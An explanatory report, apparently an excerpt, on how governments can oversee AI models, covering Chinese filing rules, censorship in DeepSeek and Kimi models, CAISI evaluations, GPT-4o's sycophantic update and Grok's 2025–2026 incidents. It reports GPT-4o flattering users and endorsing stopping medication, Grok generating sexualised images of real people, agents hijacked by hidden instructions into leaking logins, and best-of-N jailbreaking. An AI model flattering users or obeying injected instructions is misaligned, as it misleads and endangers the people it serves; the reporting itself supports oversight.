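The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Los Alamos, also followed Trump's order against Anthropic. It told its teams to pause work that used Claude and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. A laboratory that depended on Claude would have had to stop using it even if it owned the computer and stored the weights on its own disks.

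### Could a foreign government get the same terms?

No government outside the United States is publicly known to have Claude's weights on its own classified network. If the French defence ministry asked for them, it would need Anthropic to agree and the US government not to object. Foreign governments can already buy something similar from Google, which installs Gemini on air-gapped systems.

Sending the weights to Paris would be an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had faced no export restrictions before the June order. The Commerce Department could issue another such order just before the ministry received a new version. A copy already on a sealed French network could have kept running through the June shutdown if the ministry had been willing to face the legal consequences.

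Anthropic would also have to trust France not to copy the weights or retrain the model to remove its refusals. In the United States it can take the government to court, as it did in March, and American law protects its trade secrets. It would have less recourse against a foreign defence ministry and no way to see inside the network. Confidential computing would help only partly, because a sealed network has no connection for the developer's remote checks. Someone would have to carry in the key to the weights, and after that Anthropic would have to trust the ministry.

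The ministry would also need its own experts to test each version, and it might not get a model made for its needs. Anthropic trained Claude Gov for American agencies, one of which had signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. A smaller buyer might have to accept a commercial version that sometimes refuses to handle classified documents.

The contract would also need different wording. The limit Anthropic defended against Hegseth covers mass surveillance of Americans, so it does not protect French citizens from American use of Claude. France could ask for an equivalent promise about its own citizens, but Anthropic could not enforce either promise on the Pentagon's network.

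France would have much less leverage over Anthropic than Hegseth had. It could refuse to buy, but it could not threaten Anthropic with the Defense Production Act or exclude it from American defence work. Even with those threats, Hegseth did not get Anthropic to drop the two limits. France could come closer to the Pentagon's position by using a model from Mistral, which is subject to French law, but Mistral's models are less capable than the best American ones.

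## DeepSeek and Kimi run inside and outside China

A government that cannot get Claude's weights can still run a strong model on its own machines by downloading one from China. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, and Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, publish the weights of their leading models and also run those models as online services for the Chinese public. Some operators of the same weights therefore answer to the Chinese government while others don't, and comparing them shows how much depends on the host.

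### What China requires of a public chatbot

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company must carry out a security assessment and file its service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launch if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, as any general chatbot could.

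The company applies through the CAC's provincial office. Press reports in 2024 described officials questioning models themselves before approving them. TC260-003, a technical document that a national standards committee published in February 2024, sets the minimum tests that companies must run. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 builds on it.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
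|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | A random sample | No more than 5% illegal or harmful content |
| The training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 98% acceptable |
| The training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
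| Questions it should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

Some of the questions in the last row must concern China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer cannot pass by training its model to refuse everything political. On many subjects, the model needs an answer that officials accept. Because the samples are fairly small, a model that passes by refusing 285 of the 300 forbidden questions could have a true refusal rate of anywhere from about 92% to 97%.

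After launch, a provider must still keep its service in line with "core socialist values". If it finds illegal content, it must stop the model from producing it, fix the problem by retraining or other means, and report to the authorities. Officials can demand an explanation of the training data and the algorithm. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. Separate data laws require operators of critical infrastructure, and companies with personal data on large numbers of people, to store that data in mainland China.

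Some duties also apply to companies that never deal with the public. A 2023 rule on synthetic text, voices and images requires both the firms that offer a service and the firms that supply its technology to file their algorithms, according to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026).

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing, the CAC reported in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The total had been 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 955 apps that call an already filed model had registered with a provincial office. Every app must show users which model it relies on and the model's filing or registration number. The register is less useful for following updates. Only one service changed its filing details in September and October 2026, although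 developers surely updated many more models.

Chinese officials can test a model before its public release and block that release until the developer changes the model's behaviour. The published terms for Stargate UAE give the Emirati government neither power, even though the UAE will host far more computing capacity than most Chinese chatbots need.

### Apple's filing for a model on a phone

Apple launched Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, in the United States in October 2024. Two years later, it had still not released them in mainland China, as Tate (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*.

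Outside China, Apple had launched Apple Intelligence with its own models and passed some questions to ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in mainland China. The 2023 measures don't ban foreign models by name. But under TC260-003, companies building on another firm's model were supposed to choose one that had already completed filing, which in practice meant a Chinese one. Apple's Shanghai subsidiary completed its filing on 8 July 2026 with Alibaba as a partner, according to 第一财经's *国行苹果AI功能完成备案，合作方包括阿里* (2026). *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) also names Baidu as a reported partner. In November, Apple extended the filing to its tablets and laptops.

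The July filing covered a service that runs on the phone itself. 新浪网's *上线在即？Apple智能完成生成式人工智能服务备案* (2026) reports that the CAC announced it together with six similar filings, including Huawei's, Xiaomi's and Samsung's. A question that the phone answers by itself never reaches a data centre, so officials have no server to inspect or shut down. Apple still had to file because it wanted to offer the service to the Chinese public.

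The 2023 measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore run a model that has never passed the CAC's tests on a server in Hangzhou, if only its own engineers or customers abroad use it. The filing duty doesn't depend on having servers in China.

Local servers make enforcement easier in China, as they do elsewhere. But China can also act against a service with no servers there, because the measures let the CAC ask other agencies to block it, and China's national internet filters make blocking much more effective than in France. For a Chinese developer, authority over the company matters too. *DeepSeek*, by the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, notes that Chinese intelligence laws authorise access to data held by companies based in China. Moving DeepSeek's servers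 to Singapore would probably do little to limit that authority, just as moving Microsoft's servers to Dublin does little to limit the reach of the CLOUD Act.

The Chinese state's power over a model therefore comes mostly from the licence and from its authority over the developer. The servers mainly give it quicker access to records and a more reliable way to stop the service.

### DeepSeek's answers on other people's servers

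DeepSeek's own service stores prompts, responses, account details and device data on servers in China, according to CIS. But a weights file cannot send data, so if another company, such as one in France, runs DeepSeek's R1 model on its own machines with software it trusts, DeepSeek receives none of this data.

However, R1's political training comes with the weights. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected questions, mostly from Reddit and Twitter, about subjects sensitive in China. They removed any that American models treated as harmful, since most chatbots would refuse those. They kept the 10,030 that R1 would not answer properly and tried them on other models.

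| Model and setting | Share of the 10,030 questions censored |
|---|---|
| R1, in English | 100%, because the researchers chose the questions this way |
| R1, in Chinese | 99.6% |
| R1, in Korean | 81.3% |
| R1, in Farsi | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, on Microsoft's cloud | 13.4% |
| Six smaller DeepSeek models trained on R1's answers | 0.15–0.30% |
| QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, run locally | 0.13% |

To measure how often R1 censors political questions in general, which the first row does not measure, Naseh and colleagues wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored all 30 questions for 66 of the subjects. Its lowest censorship rate was two-thirds, for the Great Leap Forward.

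R1 rarely refused outright. In 97.3% of the English cases, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. This is consistent with a developer preparing for tests that penalise both forbidden answers and too many refusals, but DeepSeek has not published how it trained this behaviour.

But the study found no sign of censorship when R1 summarised or translated sensitive articles, including nearly 2,000 that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. A ministry that used R1 only to translate documents might never notice that it censors in other uses.

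The most informative result is for QwQ-32B. Alibaba is subject to the same Chinese rules as DeepSeek, but its model refused only 13 of the questions when the researchers ran it themselves. The same model was much stricter on Alibaba's own website. Chinese regulators test the service that the public uses, so a developer can pass by training the model, adding filters on its servers, or both. Alibaba seems to have relied mainly on filters for QwQ, and the downloadable model doesn't include them.

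DeepSeek restricts sensitive subjects both in the model itself and through filters in its official app. The filters screen questions and answers and can interrupt or overwrite a reply, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). Naseh and colleagues likewise found that official chat websites often block questions that the local models answer, but did not measure how often. A local copy of R1 is therefore less restricted than DeepSeek's app, but still far more restricted on these subjects than an American model.

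A foreign reseller cannot remove a filter that screens questions before they reach the model. For *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers questioned Alibaba's Qwen3 Max about Taiwan through OpenRouter, an American company that passes requests to many providers. Some questions produced an error message, which the researchers took as a sign that a filter had blocked them. Because the researchers used only online services, they could not fully separate the filter's effects from those of training.

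A model can learn political censorship from a small amount of data. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Alibaba model on 1,000 ordinary examples and added up to 30 censored answers about Taiwan. With 30, the model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. The censorship also spread to sensitive subjects that the added examples did not mention. The model's scores in mathematics and science hardly changed, so a host that tested only its general ability would have missed the censorship.

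### CAISI's tests on its own machines

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the Commerce Department. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises. In one test, DeepSeek's models agreed four times as often as the American ones with misleading claims that the Chinese Communist Party promotes. V3.1, the newest of the three, did so 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2–3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

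Moonshot's models show a similar difference between languages. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 with a larger set of questions. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A French ministry that tested the model only in French or English could conclude that it was nearly neutral, while the ministry's Chinese-speaking staff were getting different answers.

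These percentages are much lower than those of Naseh and colleagues, but the studies don't contradict each other. Naseh and colleagues selected questions that R1 censors, whereas CAISI counted how many claims from a list appeared in each model's answers.

CAISI also built agents, programs that let a model act on a computer, and tested whether malicious instructions hidden in the material they read could hijack them. Agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents using American frontier models. Some sent users' login details to the simulated attacker. Running R1-0528 in Paris keeps the prompts away from DeepSeek, but a hijacked agent could still send confidential data out of the country.

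Not all Chinese models share this weakness. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from another Beijing company. However, it was weaker than the closed American models against attacks developed specially for it.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which sent Anthropic the June order, and its superiors want foreign governments to buy American AI. When the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Nine months later, foreign customers of Fable 5 may have concluded the same about American AI. Readers can still check CAISI's results, because anyone can download the DeepSeek models and run similar tests.

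Because CAISI had the weights, it could test the models without relying on their developers. It downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran it on its own cloud servers. It first reproduced some of the developer's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro with this approach, it found that the model was about eight months behind American models. DeepSeek's published results were more optimistic, putting V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier. The results differed partly because CAISI used tests that were not public.

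CAISI warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results from a downloaded copy of the model, especially on safeguards. A government that tests a downloaded copy on its own servers therefore has to test the developer's app as well to find out what its citizens get from it.

### Retraining R1

A state that dislikes what R1 was trained to say about Taiwan can retrain the model, since it has the weights. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained R1 in February 2025. It identified about 300 subjects that R1 censored, trained the model on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and published the result as R1 1776.

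In one test, Naseh and colleagues asked R1 1776 their 10,030 questions through Perplexity's service and found no censored answers. Perplexity reported that the model reasoned as well as the original.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version. Instead of a fixed list of questions, they used a program that searched for subjects the model refused and used each one to look for more. The full-precision model passed, but when they compressed it to 8 bits per parameter, which roughly halves the memory it needs, it again refused to discuss subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. The same refusals occurred in Perplexity's own service until April 2025. The retraining had apparently suppressed the old behaviour without removing it, and slightly rounding the weights brought it back.

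A regulator should therefore test the compressed version that people will use. The earlier tests for checking which model a service is running would help confirm that the operator has not compressed it further since.

The two studies also got different results for the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Perplexity started from. Naseh and colleagues found censorship in only 0.15% of their questions, while Rager and colleagues found that the model refused to discuss many subjects sensitive to the Party. Their methods may explain the difference, since a program that searches for refusals should find more than a fixed list of questions. Either way, a low censorship rate on a fixed list is weak evidence that a model has no political restrictions.

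A model retrained to stop refusing questions can also answer them inaccurately. Naseh and colleagues took 600 of their questions and compared R1 1776's answers with those they got from the original R1 by working around its refusals. One OpenAI model judged the original more accurate in 58% of cases, and another in 62.5%. In one example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The size of the difference is uncertain, because Naseh and colleagues were comparing Perplexity's model with their own method and AI judges make mistakes. But a retrained model needs checking for new errors as well as the old refusals.

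Naseh and colleagues point out that retraining a model of R1's size is also too expensive for most university laboratories. A large state could afford it, but a smaller one would probably have to use a company's retrained version and trust that company's choices about what counts as a neutral answer.

### Italy and the copies it could not recall

DeepSeek published R1's weights on 20 January 2025. Eight days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the company what personal data it collected, why, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's app stores in Italy the next day. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

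DeepSeek had no office or server in Italy for the Garante to inspect. The Garante could still make the service much harder to get, because app stores obey Italian law. But it could do nothing about the weights, which people around the world had been downloading for ten days. Microsoft had also added R1 to its own cloud the day before the order. Neither the Garante nor DeepSeek could delete those copies or find out who had them.

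The Garante's order dealt with personal data going to DeepSeek. A local copy sends DeepSeek no personal data, so in that sense the downloads solved the problem that worried the Garante. If an Italian hospital runs R1 in Milan, its patients' data stay in Milan, and the Garante can inspect the hospital, fine it or order it to stop.

A server's location gives a state the most authority in this case. The operator in Milan has a usable copy of the weights, so it can carry out an order to hand over its logs, let the model be tested, retrain it or switch it off. By contrast, an AWS engineer in Paris who gets an order to change how Fable 5.1 behaves has to pass it on to Anthropic. But the Garante's authority over the hospital does not extend to an unknown person who runs the same model on a rented server in another country.

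### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. In the days between, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested how well the model could carry out cyberattacks. They published the results on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

On ExploitBench, the benchmark of 41 browser vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe kind of exploit. The benchmark also gives credit for partial progress, and by that measure Kimi K3 scored 32%. The previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 24%.

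In the simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven. The network had no defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company with competent security staff would be a harder target.

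Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so an ordinary Moonshot customer could get results close to the testers'. The testers had switched off the American models' filters, so ordinary customers of those models could not get similar results.

The institutes ran only some of their usual tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and based their overall rating of the model's cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. They don't explain the problem further. They probably lacked their own copy, since Moonshot had not yet published the weights. CAISI had downloaded GLM-5.2, and its report on that model covers many more subjects.

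Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights under its own licence, which allows other companies to run the model on their own machines, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Running it takes serious equipment. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the memory they take up is:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

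| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | Nvidia H200 chips (141 GB each) | Nvidia B300 chips (288 GB each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 terabytes | 40 | 20 |
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 10 | 5 |

Moonshot released its earlier K2 Thinking model with most of its weights at 4 bits. If Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3, the K3 weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, or somewhat more because some parts usually stay at higher precision. The chip counts are minimums, since running a model also takes memory for ongoing conversations. One server with eight B300s would probably be enough for a small group of users, and a ministry could afford that. Serving a whole civil service would take many such machines, and they would almost certainly contain American chips.

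### What a state gains, and what nobody can do any more

A state that runs Kimi K3 on its own machines has most of what the Pentagon had with Claude, including the power to test the model and keep it running, and it can also retrain the model. But it lacks the training records, so it may not know which hidden behaviours to look for, and its tests could miss an unusual trigger, as the Pentagon's could have.

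The methods that remove political refusals also remove refusals to help with an attack, and CAISI notes that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards. When Amazon found a jailbreak in Fable 5, Anthropic could withdraw the model and bring it back with a new filter for every customer. If somebody finds a dangerous use of Kimi K3, Moonshot can publish a safer version, but attackers can keep using the old one.

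Nobody can watch for misuse across all the copies either. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 2025 espionage campaign in which a group Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic detected it because the attackers used its service. If they had run Kimi K3 on their own servers, Moonshot would have seen nothing. Hidden marks in a model's output would not help much, because anyone with the weights can find and remove them, as *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) points out in the case of DeepSeek.

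These drawbacks come from Moonshot's decision to publish the weights, and a state cannot avoid them by declining to use the model. If France refused to host Kimi K3, it would lose a model it can test and keep, and French companies would still face the same attackers. The loss of central control is therefore a weak reason for a government to reject using a model that is already public. It is a much stronger reason for caution when a government decides whether its own developers may publish the next, more capable model.

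Nobody can take Kimi K3 away, but Moonshot could keep its successor closed, or Beijing could tell it to. Woodward and Rogoyski think relying on open weights as a hedge carries more political risk than people commonly assume. For now, Beijing is courting foreign partners. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the day after Kimi K3 came out, President Xi Jinping promised to cooperate on AI with countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. If that policy changed, a state that had built its services on Chinese weights would still have a working model, but it would need its own engineers or a different supplier to avoid falling behind.

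## Developer updates that change a model everywhere: GPT-4o and Grok

A state that downloads Kimi K3 keeps the version it tested until it chooses another. But most people use AI models as online services. The developer can replace the model, rewrite its instructions or change the rules on customers' data within hours, without moving the servers.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, then the app's main model. The new version agreed with people too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. In one widely shared exchange, it congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking their medication.

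OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what changed in training. Part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI decides how much weight each gets. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

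An example with invented numbers shows how that can go wrong. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on approval, the totals are:

frank = 0.8 + 0.4w

flattering = 0.5 + 0.9w

At a weight of 0.2, the frank answer scores 0.88 and the flattering one 0.68. Training favours flattery at any weight above 0.6, even though nobody has told the model to flatter.

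OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes contributed. Besides adding the new signal, the update changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison liked it. But the comparison relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, so it was likely to reward sycophancy, as the training had. None of the evaluations used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the good results from users.

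The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted five days, and no government helped end it. A regulator that wanted to test the update before its citizens used it would have had no warning, because OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it in advance. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates.

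### Who could have refused the update

A French company whose staff used ChatGPT could not have kept the old version, as far as OpenAI's account shows. Two months earlier, OpenAI had begun offering European business customers the option to store their ChatGPT data in Europe, but this did not affect which model answered.

Willison (2025) describes the updated model as a custom version used by ChatGPT. Companies that built their own software on GPT-4o could request a version by its date, which is called version pinning. The version that Microsoft was still selling in June 2026 with processing fixed in France dated from November 2024, five months before the flattering update. A customer using that version would have avoided the problem whether the server was in France or Virginia.

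Pinning gives a ministry time to test a new version before switching to it, but the developer or cloud company decides when to retire the old one. Anthropic's policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and AWS has generally promised to keep models on Bedrock for at least a year. Microsoft lets customers choose automatic upgrades or keep a version until it is retired, but customers who keep it lose service if they haven't switched by then.

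People who use the ChatGPT app have less protection. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the app when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. After complaints, it restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, then removed it again in February 2026. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but that promise does not entitle anyone to keep using them.

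Pinning also keeps only the weights unchanged. A customer who had pinned Fable 5 in June 2026 still got the stricter filter that Anthropic added after the US order. Local hosting can make pinning less useful if the only versions available locally are old and close to retirement.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers questions in its own app and website and replies publicly to users of X, Musk's social network. In 2025, three changes to its system prompt caused trouble.

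In February, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. In May, another change led Grok to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said this change was also unauthorised and began publishing Grok's system prompts so outsiders could check them.

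In July, xAI itself instructed Grok to be less cautious about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Grok then wrote posts praising Hitler. xAI apologised and removed the faulty instructions, which it said had been active for 16 hours. The day after those posts, a Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts because Grok had insulted President Erdoğan and others. The order could hide the blocked posts in Turkey, but correcting the instructions was up to xAI, which had started to do so before the court acted.

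A few sentences of text had changed Grok's answers for users around the world. Publishing the prompts improved oversight because anyone in any country could then read them. But xAI published them voluntarily, and outsiders still had to trust that the company was using the published text.

### The images of January 2026

Grok could also edit photographs. From May 2025, some users of X asked it to replace women's clothes with bikinis or underwear, and in late December this became a craze. A user could reply to a stranger's photo with a short request, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. A 24-hour count in early January found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudified" images an hour. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. A campaign group extrapolated that figure from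 a sample, so the exact number is uncertain.

Governments responded within days. *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026) reports that these two countries were the first to block Grok. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists India, France, Canada and the EU among those that called for action against X. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, took up the case.

| Date in 2026 | Governments | X and xAI |
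|---|---|---|
| 2 January | French ministers report Grok to prosecutors; India gives X 72 hours to explain what it is doing | |
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X | |
| 9 January | Japan asks X's local subsidiary for improvements | Grok's account on X stops making images for users who don't pay |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
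| 14 January | California opens an investigation | X announces a worldwide restriction and a second one for certain countries |
| 16 January | The Philippines blocks Grok | |
| 21–23 January | The Philippines and then Malaysia lift their blocks | xAI promises the Philippines to remove certain tools; X tells Malaysia it has added safeguards |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation | |
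| 1 February | Indonesia lifts its block | |
| 3 February | French police search X's Paris offices; the UK's data protection regulator opens investigations | |
| By 19 March | | Grok's own app and website limit image generation to paying users |
| June | Canada's privacy commissioner finds that Grok broke Canadian law | |
| Early December | An EU ban on nudification tools takes effect | |

### How well the restrictions held

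X announced two restrictions on 14 January, in a statement quoted by DW. The first, which X described as global, stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It applied to all users, including paying ones. The second was a geoblock, which disables a feature based on where the user appears to be. It stopped users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear through Grok on X, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". As X worded them, neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website.

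The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested the result with photos of themselves and one another. Grok's public account produced far fewer images than before. But between 14 and 16 January, the chatbot produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests, and in 31 of those cases the reporters had warned it that the person was especially vulnerable. On 27 and 28 January, it did so for 29 of 43 requests. The fall from 82% to 67% may reflect a change by xAI, but with samples this small it could also be chance. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused all of the same or nearly identical requests, which shows that a developer could build a model that declined them.

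CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* describes a test on 26 January by a reporter in Britain. The reporter used Grok directly, and then through a virtual private network (VPN) that made them appear to be in Belgium or the United States. Grok produced digitally undressed images each time. It also did so for paying users of X, despite the restriction that X had called global.

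The phrase "where it's illegal" may explain part of the failure. Sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime in Britain, but creating one became a crime only on 6 February, according to Ofcom (2026). A company that geoblocks country by country has to decide what each country's law covers, and it can interpret the law narrowly. But this does not explain why the worldwide restriction failed, because that restriction did not depend on local law. In June, journalists were still finding sexual deepfakes that Grok had made.

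### Offices, access and criminal law

None of these governments is known to have relied on the location of Grok's servers. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked access within their countries. India could threaten to remove X's legal immunity for what its users post. France used criminal law, and authorities there searched X's Paris offices. French prosecutors summoned Musk to a hearing in April and continued without him when he did not attend.

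The EU and Britain acted under laws on online platforms, which apply because people there use X. The Commission, however, told CBS News that it was investigating Grok's integration into X and not the separate app, because its law regulates only certain designated platforms. Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service, because the British law covers mainly search and content that users share with one another. A server in London would not have changed this, because the British law's coverage depends on what a service does.

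California could act as xAI's home state because the company has its headquarters there. Its best-known data centre is in Memphis, Tennessee, but three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in California over sexual images that a Grok user had made of them. Officials in Memphis have had authority over the data centre's gas turbines and their effect on air quality, but their permits don't cover which images Grok may generate.

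Investigations have been slower than blocks. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) was still open on 14 October, nine months after it began, and Ofcom had not yet issued even a provisional decision. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. During the investigation, Ofcom told X that some accounts could see pornography without proving their age, and X fixed this immediately. That problem had little to do with Grok, but the fix shows that a regulator can sometimes get a change well before it imposes a fine.

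Physical presence in a country does make fines easier to collect. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a parliamentary committee, says it can be particularly hard to recover money from foreign sites with no assets in Britain. A server would count as an asset only if the company owned it, and many companies rent theirs. A local bank account or British advertisers would probably be more useful to the regulator.

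### Fable 5's retention rule

Developers also change how they treat customers' data. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule applied on every cloud that offered them because, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, its policies for such models "follow the model".

Most users noticed nothing, because Anthropic already kept conversations from its consumer apps. The rule affected organisations that had arranged for zero retention. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that, at launch, they could not use Fable 5 on Bedrock with zero retention. AWS still blocks requests to Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 from accounts set to zero retention, unless the customer has an exemption. Zero-retention customers could keep using older models such as Opus 4.8.

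Anthropic had a serious reason for the rule. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. A filter that checks each prompt separately and keeps no record may miss the attack. But the rule forced the customers with the strictest duties of confidentiality to give up either their privacy arrangements or the best model on general sale.

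Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement within three months. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the change to pushback from business customers, and notes that the month before, OpenAI had announced a way to monitor for misuse without retaining prompts. Under the replacement described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, automated systems still look for misuse over a period of time, but the customer can store the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Warnings go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations. Until this system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention.

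Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. The company does not credit any government in its account. Large customers used their spending and the possibility of moving to OpenAI to obtain a change in how Anthropic oversees its most capable public models.

The new arrangement could help a local regulator. If a French bank keeps its own records of what its staff asked Claude, French supervisors can demand them from the bank without going through AWS or Anthropic. But the supervisors could not change the filters, which Anthropic still applies to all traffic. Anthropic can also modify or withdraw the zero-retention option.

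### Canada and reports to the police

Canada got OpenAI to change its policy after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for violent content. Its staff had considered telling the police but decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan.

When this became public, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa and warned that the government would act if the company did not. OpenAI then told them it had made its criteria for reporting users more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company would consider a report. OpenAI said it would have reported the account under the new criteria and promised Canadian police a direct point of contact.

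The ministers did not need servers in Canada for this, because they could threaten a new law. OpenAI also had a strong interest in showing the public everywhere that it would not stay silent again, so it is hard to say how much the ministers' pressure contributed. The direct contact was for Canada, but OpenAI presented the looser criteria as part of its general procedure, so they could also affect a user in Lyon.

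That user might reasonably object that a company's employees decide whom to report to the police, whereas a warrant for chat records requires a judge. With looser criteria, employees should catch more people who are planning violence, but they will also report more people who are writing fiction or venting.

### Does access to a market explain the changes?

The Grok case supports the view that market access matters more than hosting, but a government's readiness to block the service seems to have mattered more than the size of its market. Japan is one of X's largest markets. Its government asked for improvements and warned that it might issue guidance under its AI law, which has no penalties, and more than a week later X had not replied. Malaysia has far fewer users, but it blocked Grok and restored access 12 days later, after X said it had added safeguards. The Philippines got a promise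 in five days.

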